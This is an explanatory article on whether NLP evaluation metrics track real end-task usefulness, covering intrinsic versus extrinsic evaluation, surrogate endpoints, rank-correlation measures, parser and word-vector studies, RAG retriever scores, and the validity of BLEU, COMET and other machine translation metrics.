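# Downstream validity of NLP evaluation metrics: whether better scores mean better systems

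## What it means for a metric to track the end task

Researchers compare natural language processing (NLP) systems using metrics, which are rules for turning a system's outputs into a number, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly. The end task is the job that a person or another program ultimately uses the output for. A metric has downstream validity to the degree that improvements in its score accompany improvements in the end task. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about which metrics have this validity.

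Belz (2009), in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, describes a case where users' ratings did not match their task performance. In a 2005 experiment by Law and colleagues, doctors saw the same medical data as graphs and as written descriptions. They rated the graphs more highly but made better diagnoses with the texts. A developer who relied on doctors' ratings would have counted a switch from text to graphs as an improvement, even though it made diagnosis worse.

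### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Most NLP metrics measure how closely a system's output matches a reference answer, which is the output a person has written down as the one the system should produce for that test item. *Evaluation of NLP Systems* (Resnik and Lin, 2010) gives the example of a search engine with a component that reduces sentences to facts of the form subject, relation, object. From a phrase about Thomas Edison's patent of the electric light bulb, the component should extract "Thomas Edison, patented, bulbs". The engine can then match a user's question to a document that words the same fact differently.

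A developer could score this component alone by comparing its output with reference facts for a sample of sentences. Precision would be the share of extracted facts that are correct, recall the share of reference facts that the component found, and the F-measure a single figure combining them. This is intrinsic evaluation, which scores a system on its own defined subtask. Extrinsic evaluation scores it by its effect on the end task. Here the developer would put users' questions to the whole search engine, with the component and then without it (or with a rival in its place), and check the answers. Resnik and Lin also describe laboratory tests in which real users look for answers, and evaluation after release, when the system is judged by whether people come back.

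The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation in NLP comes from *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems* (Sparck Jones and Galliers, 1996). Intrinsic criteria concern a system's own objectives, while extrinsic criteria concern its function in the setup around it, including the people. Whether a measurement is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what is being evaluated. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), Sparck Jones imagined a program that teaches architecture students to design houses and takes typed questions from them. Measuring how fast the students learn is intrinsic evaluation if the program and its students are evaluated together, but extrinsic if only the part that reads the typed questions is being evaluated.

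Intrinsic scores dominate for practical reasons. Once the answer key exists, a test costs little, gives the same number on every run, and can be used by other laboratories on their own systems. Studies with people are slow, often need dozens of subjects, and produce inconsistent judgments; Resnik and Lin remark that researchers have little patience for long waits between experiments. Testing a component extrinsically also requires a larger system to put it in. *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, a 2012 paper, points out that how to use a linguistic annotation inside an application is itself a research question, so much of the result depends on how the component was integrated. Belz adds that the expense recurs with every new data set and every new group of systems. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, writes that academic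 laboratories often cannot run a proper extrinsic evaluation, so they use intrinsic scores to approximate one.

Using a subtask metric to approximate performance on the end task assumes that improving on the subtask leads to improvement on the end task. Sparck Jones (2001) spelled out this assumption for speech recognition in *Automatic language and information processing*. The standard metric for speech recognition is word error rate, which counts the words that a transcript wrongly inserts, drops or substitutes. But a program that searches recordings normally discards word order and small grammatical words before searching. If a recognizer improved only on those small words, its error rate would fall but the search results would not change.

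### Three questions about a metric

Arguments for a metric often conflate three questions: whether it agrees with human ratings, whether it predicts performance on the end task, and whether improving a system's score on it also improves that performance.

Researchers usually check a metric by correlating its scores with people's ratings of the same outputs. Belz calls this a closed circle. If the metric and the raters disagree, researchers conclude that the metric is bad, so no result could show that the ratings were wrong. Yet a rating is itself a stand-in for usefulness. Belz cites an experiment in which people rated overlong descriptions as highly as concise ones but did worse on a visual identification task when they used the overlong ones. In another experiment, on 15 language generation systems, eight intrinsic measures agreed strongly with one another, but none had a significant positive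 correlation with any of three measures of task performance.

To find out whether a metric predicts the end task, researchers have to measure both the metric and the task outcome for several systems, then check whether the higher-scoring systems do better on the task. Few studies have done this. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) covers 34 papers that compared BLEU, a metric of word overlap used mainly in machine translation, with human evaluations. Only one of them correlated the scores of whole systems with task outcomes.

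Whether changes that raise a system's metric score also improve the end task is even harder to establish. A change that raises the score may not improve the end task, even if the two correlate well across existing systems. If a comparison mixes old, weak systems with new, strong ones, the strong ones will probably do better on almost any sensible measure, so almost any sensible metric will correlate with usefulness. But if a developer then makes answers longer because the metric happens to reward length, the score rises without the system gaining whatever made the strong ones better. Testing whether a change improves both requires experiments that change a system and measure the effect on the metric and the end task, ideally by randomly assigning users to the old and new versions (an A/B test).

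### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug trials face the same problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Reiter compares an NLP metric to viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, which a trial of an AIDS drug may measure instead of whether patients live longer or better. Surrogates can mislead. Belz notes that the drug cholestyramine lowers cholesterol, but researchers found it had no effect on overall mortality. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the lung cancer drug gefitinib because tumors responded to it. Two placebo-controlled trials later showed no significant survival benefit, and the agency restricted the drug's use in 2005.

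A blood marker can correlate with survival across patients and still fail to predict which treatments extend survival. To find out whether it does, statisticians compare many trials and check whether the treatments that change the marker more also change survival more. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this test to products built on language models, treating each change to the product as a trial. In one example, a customer-support agent, the metric is whether a reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. The criterion, or the outcome used to check the metric, is whether the problem is solved without a hand-off to a human or a second contact within seven days. A team with a log of past changes can then check whether the changes that raised the metric most also raised real resolutions most.

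Measurement noise makes the relationship between a metric and an outcome look weaker than it is. Let R² be the share of the variation in true outcome effects that the true metric effects account for. By Schultzberg's formula, the R² that a team observes in a large log is the true R² multiplied by two reliabilities, one for the metric effects and one for the outcome effects. Each reliability is the share of the observed variance in those effects that is real rather than noise. If the true R² is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the team would see 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might wrongly give up on a useful metric.

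Schultzberg then ran the analysis on 183 headline changes that the website Upworthy had tested on randomly assigned readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was clicks. Both reliabilities were fairly high, at 0.93 and 0.74, so noise could hide only about a third of any relationship. The corrected R² was only 0.023, so changes in the clarity rating were almost no help in predicting changes in clicks. This is weak evidence about metrics in general, since clarity is an odd stand-in for clicks, as Schultzberg acknowledges, but it does show that a precise metric can still be useless for a given decision.

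The comparison with medicine makes NLP validation look stronger than it is, because medical studies check a surrogate against clinical outcomes, while most NLP studies check a metric against ratings. Reiter suspects that medical researchers would not accept this. Reiter also adapts a scale for the strength of the link from the criteria of a German institute that assesses treatments. On this scale, a correlation of 0.85 or more is high, 0.70 to 0.85 is medium, and anything lower is too weak to rely on.

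### Measuring how well a metric tracks

The table below shows five invented systems that each handled 100 requests. It gives each system's average metric score, the share of requests on which the user's task succeeded, and separate average scores for the outputs that led to success and those that led to failure.

| System | Average metric score | Task success | Average score, successes | Average score, failures |
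|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| B | 30 | 62% | 28.1 | 33.1 |
| C | 32 | 60% | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| D | 34 | 66% | 32.3 | 37.3 |
| E | 36 | 64% | 34.2 | 39.2 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points on a plot of metric score against task success lie to a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1. Across all five systems it is 0.99, mostly because system A does far worse than the others on both measures. Among the other four, it is 0.60.

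Rank correlation depends only on order. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which gives 0.80 for the five systems. Pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the criterion, is easier to interpret. The metric gets two of the ten pairs wrong, ranking C above B and E above D, so its pairwise accuracy is also 0.80. Random guessing would get about 0.50.

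Kendall's tau, another common rank correlation, is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the number of pairs. With no ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so

tau = 2 × (pairwise accuracy) − 1.

In the table, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Without A, the metric orders four of six pairs correctly, and tau drops to 0.33. A developer choosing among B, C, D and E should care about this lower figure. Following the metric would lead them to choose E, but users do best with D. All these figures are fragile because there are so few systems. One more pair in the wrong order would lower tau from 0.60 to 0.40.

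The comparisons so far are system-level, because they use one average per system. A segment-level comparison tests whether the metric scores good individual outputs above bad ones. The last two columns of the table show the reverse, with failed outputs scoring five points higher than successful ones within every system. This could happen if hard requests draw long answers and the metric rewards length. Although the metric orders the systems tolerably well, someone who used it to choose which of a system's answers to show a user would tend to show the wrong ones.

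Segment-level figures also depend on how researchers group the outputs. If they pool all 500, the successes average 29.3 and the failures 27.3, so higher scores now seem to go with success. The reversal comes from system A, which produced 80 of the 228 failures and scores low on successes and failures alike.

### How often researchers raise the question

Dhar and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluation Revisited*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 that criticize how NLP researchers evaluate their systems, and sorted the complaints into 22 concerns, including downstream validity. Downstream validity came up in 8.5% of the papers from 1981 to 2021 and in 2.5% of those from 2022 to 2024. Over the same periods, the share of papers that raised reproducibility rose from 1.7% to 15.0%.

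The percentages represent about 15 of 177 papers and 2 of 80. In a simple test of two proportions, the drop falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, and two more papers in the later period would have doubled its share. The work is also a scoping review, which maps the themes of a literature without trying to find every paper. Language models were instructed to prefer a single label per paper when proposing labels, and the authors then checked them all by hand. A paper mainly about human ratings could therefore discuss downstream validity without being counted. The evidence for a decline is suggestive at best, but these limitations less easily explain the low share in both periods.

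Dhar and Søgaard also compared their 22 concerns with the checklists that authors fill in when they submit papers to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The ACL checklist touches on eight of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist on six. Both include questions about statistics and about how authors split training data from test data, but neither includes a request for evidence that a better score means a more useful system.

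## Tagging, parsing and word-vector scores, and the programs that use them

Before large language models, developers built most language systems as chains of components, each working on the output of the one before. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. A parser works out the sentence's grammatical structure, often as a tree that links each word to its head, the word it depends on. Later systems also took word vectors as input. These are lists of numbers that represent words, computed from large amounts of text so that words with similar neighbors get similar lists.

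Taggers, parsers and word vectors each have their own intrinsic metric. A tagger's accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly. A parser's labeled attachment score is the share of words it links to the right head with the right relation, such as subject or object. For word vectors, researchers take pairs of words that people have rated for similarity, compute the similarity of the two vectors in each pair, and report the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the human ratings.

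### Induced tags and parsing

*Evaluating Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging for Grammar Induction* (Headden, McClosky and Charniak, 2008) tested whether better tags lead to better parses, using taggers that learn without labeled examples. These taggers sort words into unnamed groups, called induced tags, so researchers need a way to compare the groups with reference tags. Many-to-one accuracy names each group after the most common reference tag in it. A tagger that splits nouns into two groups is not penalized, because both groups count as nouns. One-to-one accuracy matches each reference tag with at most one group, so the second group of nouns counts as errors.

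Two other metrics come from information theory and don't require naming the induced groups. Conditional entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a word's reference tag is when its induced tag is known. A group made up half of nouns and half of verbs leaves one bit of uncertainty. Variation of information adds the uncertainty about the induced tag given the reference tag, which penalizes a tagger for scattering nouns over many groups. Lower values are better on both metrics.

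Headden and colleagues tried six types of tagger, five of which were variants of the hidden Markov model, which treats the tags as a hidden sequence that generates the words. These five differed in training method, whether a word could take more than one tag, and whether they used spelling. The sixth grouped words by the common words that appear beside them. The taggers sorted the words of 20,260 Wall Street Journal sentences, usually into 10, 20 or 50 tags, with ten runs per setting. The researchers then gave the tags to three unsupervised parsers, which learn without example trees, and scored the parses of sentences of up to ten words against reference trees.

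The table shows how well each tagging metric agreed with the parsing results, measured by Kendall's tau. A positive value means better tags went with better parses. The middle column gives the range over six parsing scores. The last column comes from a second experiment with a supervised parser, which learns from example trees.

| Tagging metric | Unsupervised parsing | Supervised parsing |
|---|---|---|
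| One-to-one accuracy | −0.22 to 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Many-to-one accuracy | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Conditional entropy | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Variation of information | −0.25 to 0.07 | 0.25 |

Even the best value for unsupervised parsing, 0.29, means that the metric and the parser ranked only about 65% of pairs in the same order. Taggers that used spelling and 50 tags had the highest many-to-one accuracy, 0.72, but a parser that finds phrase boundaries had an F-measure of about 31 with their output. The same parser reached 59 with the output of a plain 10-tag hidden Markov model, which had a many-to-one accuracy of only 0.41.

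Headden and colleagues argue that reference tags must have some property that helps the parsers and that the metrics miss, because the same parsers do well with those tags. This is their reply to the objection that the parsers might be at fault, since their training method easily settles on a poor solution. Their results mostly support the argument. The phrase-boundary parser reached 71.5 with reference tags and at most 61.9 with induced ones. On one of the six parsing scores, though, seven of the 22 induced settings beat the reference tags. They do not identify the property, but they cite earlier work by Klein and Manning that suggests a candidate. In that work, nouns were spread over many induced tags, and the parser then missed more noun phrases.

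A supervised parser did considerably worse with induced tags than with reference tags, although Headden and colleagues had expected it to cope with poor tags because its training trees contain so much other information. The two accuracy metrics predicted the parser's results well, while the information-theoretic ones did not. This experiment provides less evidence than the first, because it covers only two types of tagger, each at 10 and 50 tags. The contrast between 0.83 and −0.19 is also hard to explain, because in the first experiment many-to-one accuracy and conditional entropy ranked these four settings in the same order on average.

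In a side study, *Masked Part-Of-Speech Model* (2022) repeated the unsupervised test with three neural taggers and a newer parser. The parser linked over 70% of words to the right head with reference tags, but no more than 45% with induced tags. The tagger with the lowest many-to-one accuracy gave slightly better parses than the other two.

### Parsers inside applications

People rarely want parse trees for their own sake. Mollá and Hutchinson, in *Intrinsic versus Extrinsic Evaluations of Parsing Systems*, compared two parsers inside a program that answers questions from Unix manual pages. Against reference annotations, the Conexor parser had a precision of 74.6% and the Link Grammar parser 54.6%. When the program used one parse per sentence, its F-measure was 0.177 with Conexor and 0.150 with Link Grammar. The Link Grammar score rose to 0.183 when the program used all of that parser's alternative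 parses. The program followed chains of links through each parse, so it recovered relations that the comparison with reference annotations had counted as missing. The final order means little because there were only 26 questions, but Conexor's large lead had mostly disappeared.

Miyao, Sætre and colleagues (2008) ran a larger comparison of eight parsers in *Task-oriented Evaluation of Syntactic Parsers and Their Representations*. The end task was to find pairs of proteins that a biomedical abstract describes as interacting. In "IL-8 recognizes and activates CXCR1", a parse shows that IL-8 is the subject of "recognizes" and CXCR1 is its object, which is strong evidence of an interaction. A classifier received the words around each pair of proteins and the path between the pair in the parse.

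The classifier's F-measure was 51.1 when it used only the words. Adding the output of parsers trained on newspaper text raised it to between 54.5 and 56.1 in the one format that all of them could supply. Retraining on biomedical abstracts added another 3.1 points for one parser but only 0.2 for another. The F-measure was only 52.0 to 53.7 when the newspaper-trained parsers supplied phrase-structure trees instead of links between words. The fastest retrained parser processed the whole collection in 111 seconds, compared with 2,125 for the slowest, and came within 0.1 points of the best result from any single parser. A developer could therefore reasonably have chosen a parser for this application on speed.

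This comparison could not show directly whether parsing scores predict extraction performance, because the parsers' outputs differ too much in form for one score to cover them fairly. The follow-up by Miyao, Sagae and colleagues (2009), *Evaluating contributions of natural language parsers to protein–protein interaction extraction*, avoided this problem by training a single parser on different amounts of text. As the training set grew from 100 to 8,000 sentences, parsing accuracy rose from about 72.5% to 85.6%, and extraction scores closely tracked the increase. The parsing score was therefore a good guide to which version of the parser to use. It was a poor guide to the size of the benefit, because each point of parsing accuracy brought only about a quarter of a point in extraction, or roughly three points for the whole 13-point gain.

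*The 2018 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation* (Fares, Oepen and colleagues, 2018) tested parsers from sixteen teams, plus a baseline parser, in three applications. One extracts biological events from research abstracts, one finds which words a negation applies to in Conan Doyle's stories, and one finds expressions of opinion and who holds them. All the parsers produced the same kind of tree, and nearly all were trained on the same permitted data. The organizers retrained each application for each parser, then computed Spearman correlations for the nine parsers whose intrinsic and extrinsic results were fully comparable.

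| Intrinsic score | Events | Negation | Opinions | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled attachment | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Labeled attachment plus tags and word features | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Fine-grained part-of-speech tags | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

(The prose of the paper swaps the two attachment figures for events. Those above come from its correlation matrix.)

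Parsing scores predicted the opinion results fairly well and the event results moderately, but labeled attachment was almost uncorrelated with the negation results. With nine parsers, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the larger correlations deserve much weight. No single score could have predicted all three applications, because they favored different parsers, and the correlation between the event and negation results was −0.41.

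The Uppsala team's parser, for example, came first on opinions and last on negation. The negation program works best with fine-grained tags, which distinguish more kinds of word, and Uppsala's parser does not produce them. Fares and colleagues suspect this explains much of its poor result on negation. If so, the 0.75 in the table partly reflects whether a parser produced fine-grained tags, since two of the nine did not.

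Differences between parsers were also smaller in the applications. Labeled attachment scores ranged from 60.5 to 84.7, while average F-measures across the three applications ranged only from 53.5 to 56.2. These ranges leave out one team that scored zero on the parsing test and another that the organizers excluded for using extra training data. The overall winner ranked seventh on labeled attachment.

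The extrinsic scores were also flawed. ArmParser, the parser with the attachment score of 60.5, tied for first place on negation. It had broken 1,089 sentences into more than 2,000 fragments, and the scoring program then compared its output with shortened, easier reference answers. All three applications are scored against reference answers, so the results show only whether better parsing improves the next program's score. Neither this shared task nor the protein studies tested whether a biologist using the extracted events would notice any difference.

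### Word vectors

Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, trained nine sets of word vectors on the same 3.8 billion words. The sets differed only in window size, the number of words on each side that count as a word's context, which ranged from 1 to 30. The researchers scored each set on eight word-similarity tests, then fed the vectors to a simple neural network that did part-of-speech tagging, chunking (dividing sentences into short phrases) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations).

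Six of the eight similarity tests correlated negatively with all three tasks. For the popular WordSim-353, the correlations were −0.88 with tagging, −0.90 with chunking and −0.75 with entity recognition, so a developer who used it to choose among these vectors would have done worse than one who chose at random. As the window grew from 1 to 30, the WordSim-353 score rose from 0.62 to 0.70, while tagging accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the F-measures for chunking and entity recognition fell by 5.4 and 1.5. MTurk-771 had weak positive correlations, between 0.27 and 0.37. Only SimLex-999 was a good predictor, with correlations of 0.98 for tagging, 1.00 for chunking and 0.85 for entity recognition.

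Chiu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tests define similarity. Most of the tests give high ratings both to near-synonyms, such as "stair" and "staircase", and to words that only share a topic, such as "rain" and "storm". SimLex-999 gives high ratings only to near-synonyms. A wide window captures topic. For example, in "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", it links "discovers" to "telescope", while a window of one word links "discovers" only to "scientist" and "star". A word's immediate neighbors are better evidence of its grammatical role, which is what a tagger needs.

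To check this explanation, they used two existing subsets of WordSim-353, one for relatedness and one for similarity. Widening the window from 1 to 30 raised the relatedness score from 0.54 to 0.65, but the similarity score only from 0.75 to 0.78. This partly fits the explanation, but if the explanation were complete, the similarity score should have fallen.

SimLex-999 may not be the best test in general, because the nine sets of vectors differ in only one setting and all three tasks depend on grammatical role. Wide windows might well be better for a program that sorts documents by topic, and the worse vectors could then score higher on SimLex-999. Tagging accuracy is also an odd criterion given Headden and colleagues' results, because it is itself a component score.

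### Retrievers in question-answering systems

Large language models have since replaced most of these chains. A single model can read an abstract and list the protein interactions without a separate tagger or parser. It learns its own word representations in training. But developers still attach other components to the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a retriever searches a collection for relevant documents and the language model writes an answer from them.

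Developers often score the retriever alone because testing the whole system is expensive and noisy. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, point out that judgments of one generated answer are hard to reuse for another, and that different models write different answers from the same documents. They combined 15 text retrievers with four RAG pipelines and measured how many facts from a reference list appeared in the answers. Retrieval metrics that reward new information predicted this better than metrics that reward relevance alone, since a second document with the same facts is just as relevant but adds nothing to the answer. Retrieval scores were less closely related to the answers' coverage of the facts in pipelines that search repeatedly, because the model can adapt its queries to make up for a weak retriever.

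Large changes in some retrieval scores hardly affect the answers. To save time, many search programs use approximate methods that can miss some of the passages closest to a question. Engineers score these programs by recall, the share of the closest passages that they return. *ANN Search* (2026) reports that lowering recall from 1.0 to 0.4 changed the answers' similarity to reference answers by at most 1.2% on three sets of questions. Similarity was measured with BERTScore, which can stay high when an otherwise similar sentence contains a wrong name or number, so the answers may have worsened more than the scores suggest.

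Improvements to a retriever may also overlap. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, measured three changes separately and calculated that together they should raise a standard retrieval score by 47%. The combined system gained 17%, partly because two of the changes did some of the same filtering. Across 17 combinations, the gain fell 7% to 72% short of the prediction, with a median shortfall of 41%.

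Levy and colleagues also found that the changes that helped retrieval most were different from those that kept answers faithful to the documents, and that improving one could harm the other. A language model judged faithfulness, and its scores correlated only moderately with another model's (0.44). The size of the faithfulness effects is therefore uncertain, although the main pipelines ranked the same in a separate check with a different judge.

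## Machine translation: BLEU and its successors

A sentence can have many good translations, so a program cannot grade a translation by comparing it with a single right answer. In 2002 researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, a metric that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with one or more reference translations. It became the standard metric in machine translation. Most of the evidence about BLEU and its successors comes from human ratings rather than end tasks.

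### Scoring a sentence with BLEU

Suppose the reference is "The patient must not take this drug with milk." and a system writes "The patient must take this drug with milk." Counting the period as a word, the reference has ten words and the output nine. The reference contains all nine of the output's single words, seven of its eight two-word sequences (it lacks "must take"), five of its seven three-word sequences and three of its six four-word sequences. These four shares are the precisions p1 to p4. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so a system gains nothing by writing "the the the".

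A system could still get perfect precision by writing only the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × exp(w1 log p1 + w2 log p2 + w3 log p3 + w4 log p4)

The weights are normally 1/4 each, so the second factor is the fourth root of p1 × p2 × p3 × p4. BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where c and r are the lengths of the output and the reference. In the example, the fourth root of 1 × 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 is 0.748 and BP is e^(1 − 10/9) = 0.895, so BLEU is 0.67. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100, so they would report 67.

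The output reverses a medical instruction and still gets a BLEU score of 67. The translation "The patient must avoid milk with this drug." keeps the meaning but gets 0, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Single-sentence scores exaggerate the problem. Researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before computing the precisions, so one sentence cannot bring the score down to zero. With several references, a good paraphrase also has more chances to match.

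### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that a higher BLEU score is neither sufficient nor necessary for better translation. Against sufficiency, they argued that BLEU checks word order only within matching sequences. A translation can therefore be cut wherever two neighboring words don't match the reference, and the pieces put in any order, without lowering the score. For example, "Take this drug with milk. The patient must" scores the same as the original output above.

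A translation with k words and b matching two-word sequences can be split into k − b pieces and rearranged in (k − b)! orders without lowering its BLEU score. Callison-Burch and colleagues give an example with 18 words and 10 such matches, which allows 8! = 40,320 orders. For some sentences from a leading 2005 system, the number exceeded 10^73. Words that match nothing can also be swapped for any others, so "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" without lowering the score. People would rate most of these variants lower than the original, so a much worse translation can get the same BLEU score.

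Real systems don't shuffle their sentences like this, and fewer orders are possible as translations get closer to the reference. Callison-Burch and colleagues call the point theoretical and add two cases from practice.

The first comes from an evaluation that NIST, the US standards institute, ran in 2005. Human judges ranked one of the seven Arabic-to-English entries first, but it came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped to produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. In one sentence, it had "will not attend" where a reference translation had "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling", and neither counted as a match under BLEU. The other six entries were fully automatic statistical systems, most of which their developers had tuned to maximize BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variance in ratings of how much meaning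 the translations preserved among those six, but 14% when the seventh entry was included.

In the second case, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a rule-based system, with two statistical systems on French-to-English translation of European Parliament proceedings. They trained one statistical system on only 1/64 of the available text, so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 sentences, and Systran did far better than its BLEU score suggested. The statistical systems were trained on text from the same collection as the test references, which probably helped them match its phrasing.

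These cases support limiting the use of BLEU rather than abandoning it. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended it for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems of the same kind, but advised against using it to compare systems that work in very different ways.

### Outlier systems

The first reports on BLEU had been much more favorable. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) found that BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges for Chinese-to-English translation and at 0.98 for Arabic-to-English. But each figure came from only five systems, two of which were human translators. Almost any metric that scored professional translators clearly above the machines of 2002 would have correlated well with the ratings.

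*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found the same weakness in the yearly tests of metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups enter systems and people rate the output. Systems far worse than the rest inflated the correlations, just as system A raised the Pearson correlation from 0.60 to 0.99 in the earlier table of five invented systems.

Mathur and colleagues find such outliers by their distance from the median rating, because an extreme system distorts the mean and standard deviation. In the invented table, task success can serve as the rating. The values are 20, 62, 60, 66 and 64, with a median of 62. Their distances from it are 42, 0, 2, 4 and 2. Multiplying the median distance, 2, by 1.483 gives 2.97, a robust substitute for the standard deviation. System A is 42/2.97 = 14.1 units from the median, beyond the researchers' cutoff of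 2.5. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, it would be only 1.8 units away and would not count as an outlier.

In the WMT 2019 results, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of 22 English-to-German systems was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 when two outliers were removed. The correlation of ESIM, a neural metric trained on human ratings, fell only from 0.99 to 0.93, so the outliers had hidden most of its advantage over BLEU. YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source sentence instead of a reference, dropped from 0.92 to −0.01. Removing outliers can also make a metric look better than it is. For Gujarati-to-English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 after the removal of a poor system that BLEU had scored too high, and reporting only the second figure would hide this error.

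Mathur and colleagues then looked at all 1,362 pairs of systems, which is closer to how developers use a metric. When one system had a statistically significant BLEU lead of up to 3 points, human ratings showed no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For leads of 3 to 5 points, the share was about a quarter. These shares probably overstate how often a BLEU gain reflects no real improvement, because more ratings might have revealed differences in some of those pairs. But most published gains were only 1 to 2 points, which falls in the lower range. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people still rated one system significantly higher about half the time.

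### Learned metrics

Later metrics use neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text. The most widely used is COMET, which appeared in 2020. It uses a network trained on about 100 languages to turn the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers. A further layer combines the lists to predict the rating a person would give. Its developers trained it on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists, so COMET can give credit for "must avoid" when the reference has "must not take". Some versions judge the translation against the source alone, which is known as quality estimation.

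A learned metric such as COMET is harder to inspect than BLEU. When a BLEU score falls, a developer can list the word sequences that no longer match the reference translation, but a COMET score can't be broken down this way. COMET can also miss the kinds of errors that human raters overlook, because it was trained to predict their ratings.

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) compared old and new metrics using 2.3 million ratings that Microsoft had collected for 4,380 systems. Paid bilingual raters had scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source sentence, without seeing a reference. The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy, first over all 3,344 system pairs and then over the 1,717 pairs in which the ratings differed significantly.

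| Metric | What it uses | All pairs | Clear human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Neural, trained on ratings | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| COMET without reference | Neural, trained on ratings | 83.2% | 95.3% |
| Prism | Neural, no ratings | 80.6% | 94.5% |
| BLEURT | Neural, trained on ratings | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| ESIM | Neural, trained on ratings | 78.7% | 92.9% |
| BERTScore | Neural, no ratings | 78.3% | 92.2% |
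| chrF | Shared character sequences | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| TER | Edits needed to reach the reference | 75.6% | 89.2% |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 74.6% | 88.2% |

On the clear pairs, BLEU made the wrong decision more than three times as often as COMET (11.8% against 3.5%). The gap was much wider for transcripts of parliamentary discussions, where COMET ordered 93.6% of pairs correctly and BLEU 61.5%, although only 78 pairs were of this kind. BLEU's mistakes were not limited to tiny differences. The median difference was 1.3 points in the 203 clear pairs that it ordered wrongly.

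Reliance on BLEU may also have led developers to reject good systems. Microsoft's developers normally sent a new model to human raters only if its BLEU score had improved. When Kocmi and colleagues compared successive Microsoft models, BLEU agreed with clear human preferences in 99.4% of pairs and COMET in 98.1%. When they compared Microsoft's models with other companies' systems, which BLEU had not filtered, BLEU agreed in 90.7% of pairs and COMET in 98.4%. BLEU probably did better on Microsoft's own models because nobody had rated the ones it had rejected. Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence, since pairs that pass a BLEU filter may be easier for every metric. Settling the question would require human ratings of the rejected models.

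### How large a difference has to be

Pairwise accuracy over all pairs mixes large differences with trivial ones. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how far apart two systems' scores must be before people agree which is better. They extended the Microsoft collection to 6,530 pairs. For each size of score difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it, computed pairwise accuracy, and fitted a smooth curve to the results.

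| Metric | Accuracy over all pairs | Difference for 70% | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 70.3% | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never |
| chrF | 71.9% | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| BLEURT-20 | 78.6% | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| COMET-20 | 80.1% | 1.29 | 2.10 | 3.45 |
| COMET-22 | 78.6% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 81.4% | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| CometKiwi-22 (no reference) | 81.5% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

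When one system scores a point higher than another on COMET-22, raters also prefer it more than 90% of the time. For a one-point gain on BLEU, the figure is less than 65%. These preferences come from averaging hundreds of ratings, so a person who reads a few translations from each system might notice no difference.

A statistically significant difference between two systems' scores can still be too small for people to notice. As a test set grows, the difference stays about the same but its p-value falls, so with enough sentences even a very small difference becomes significant.

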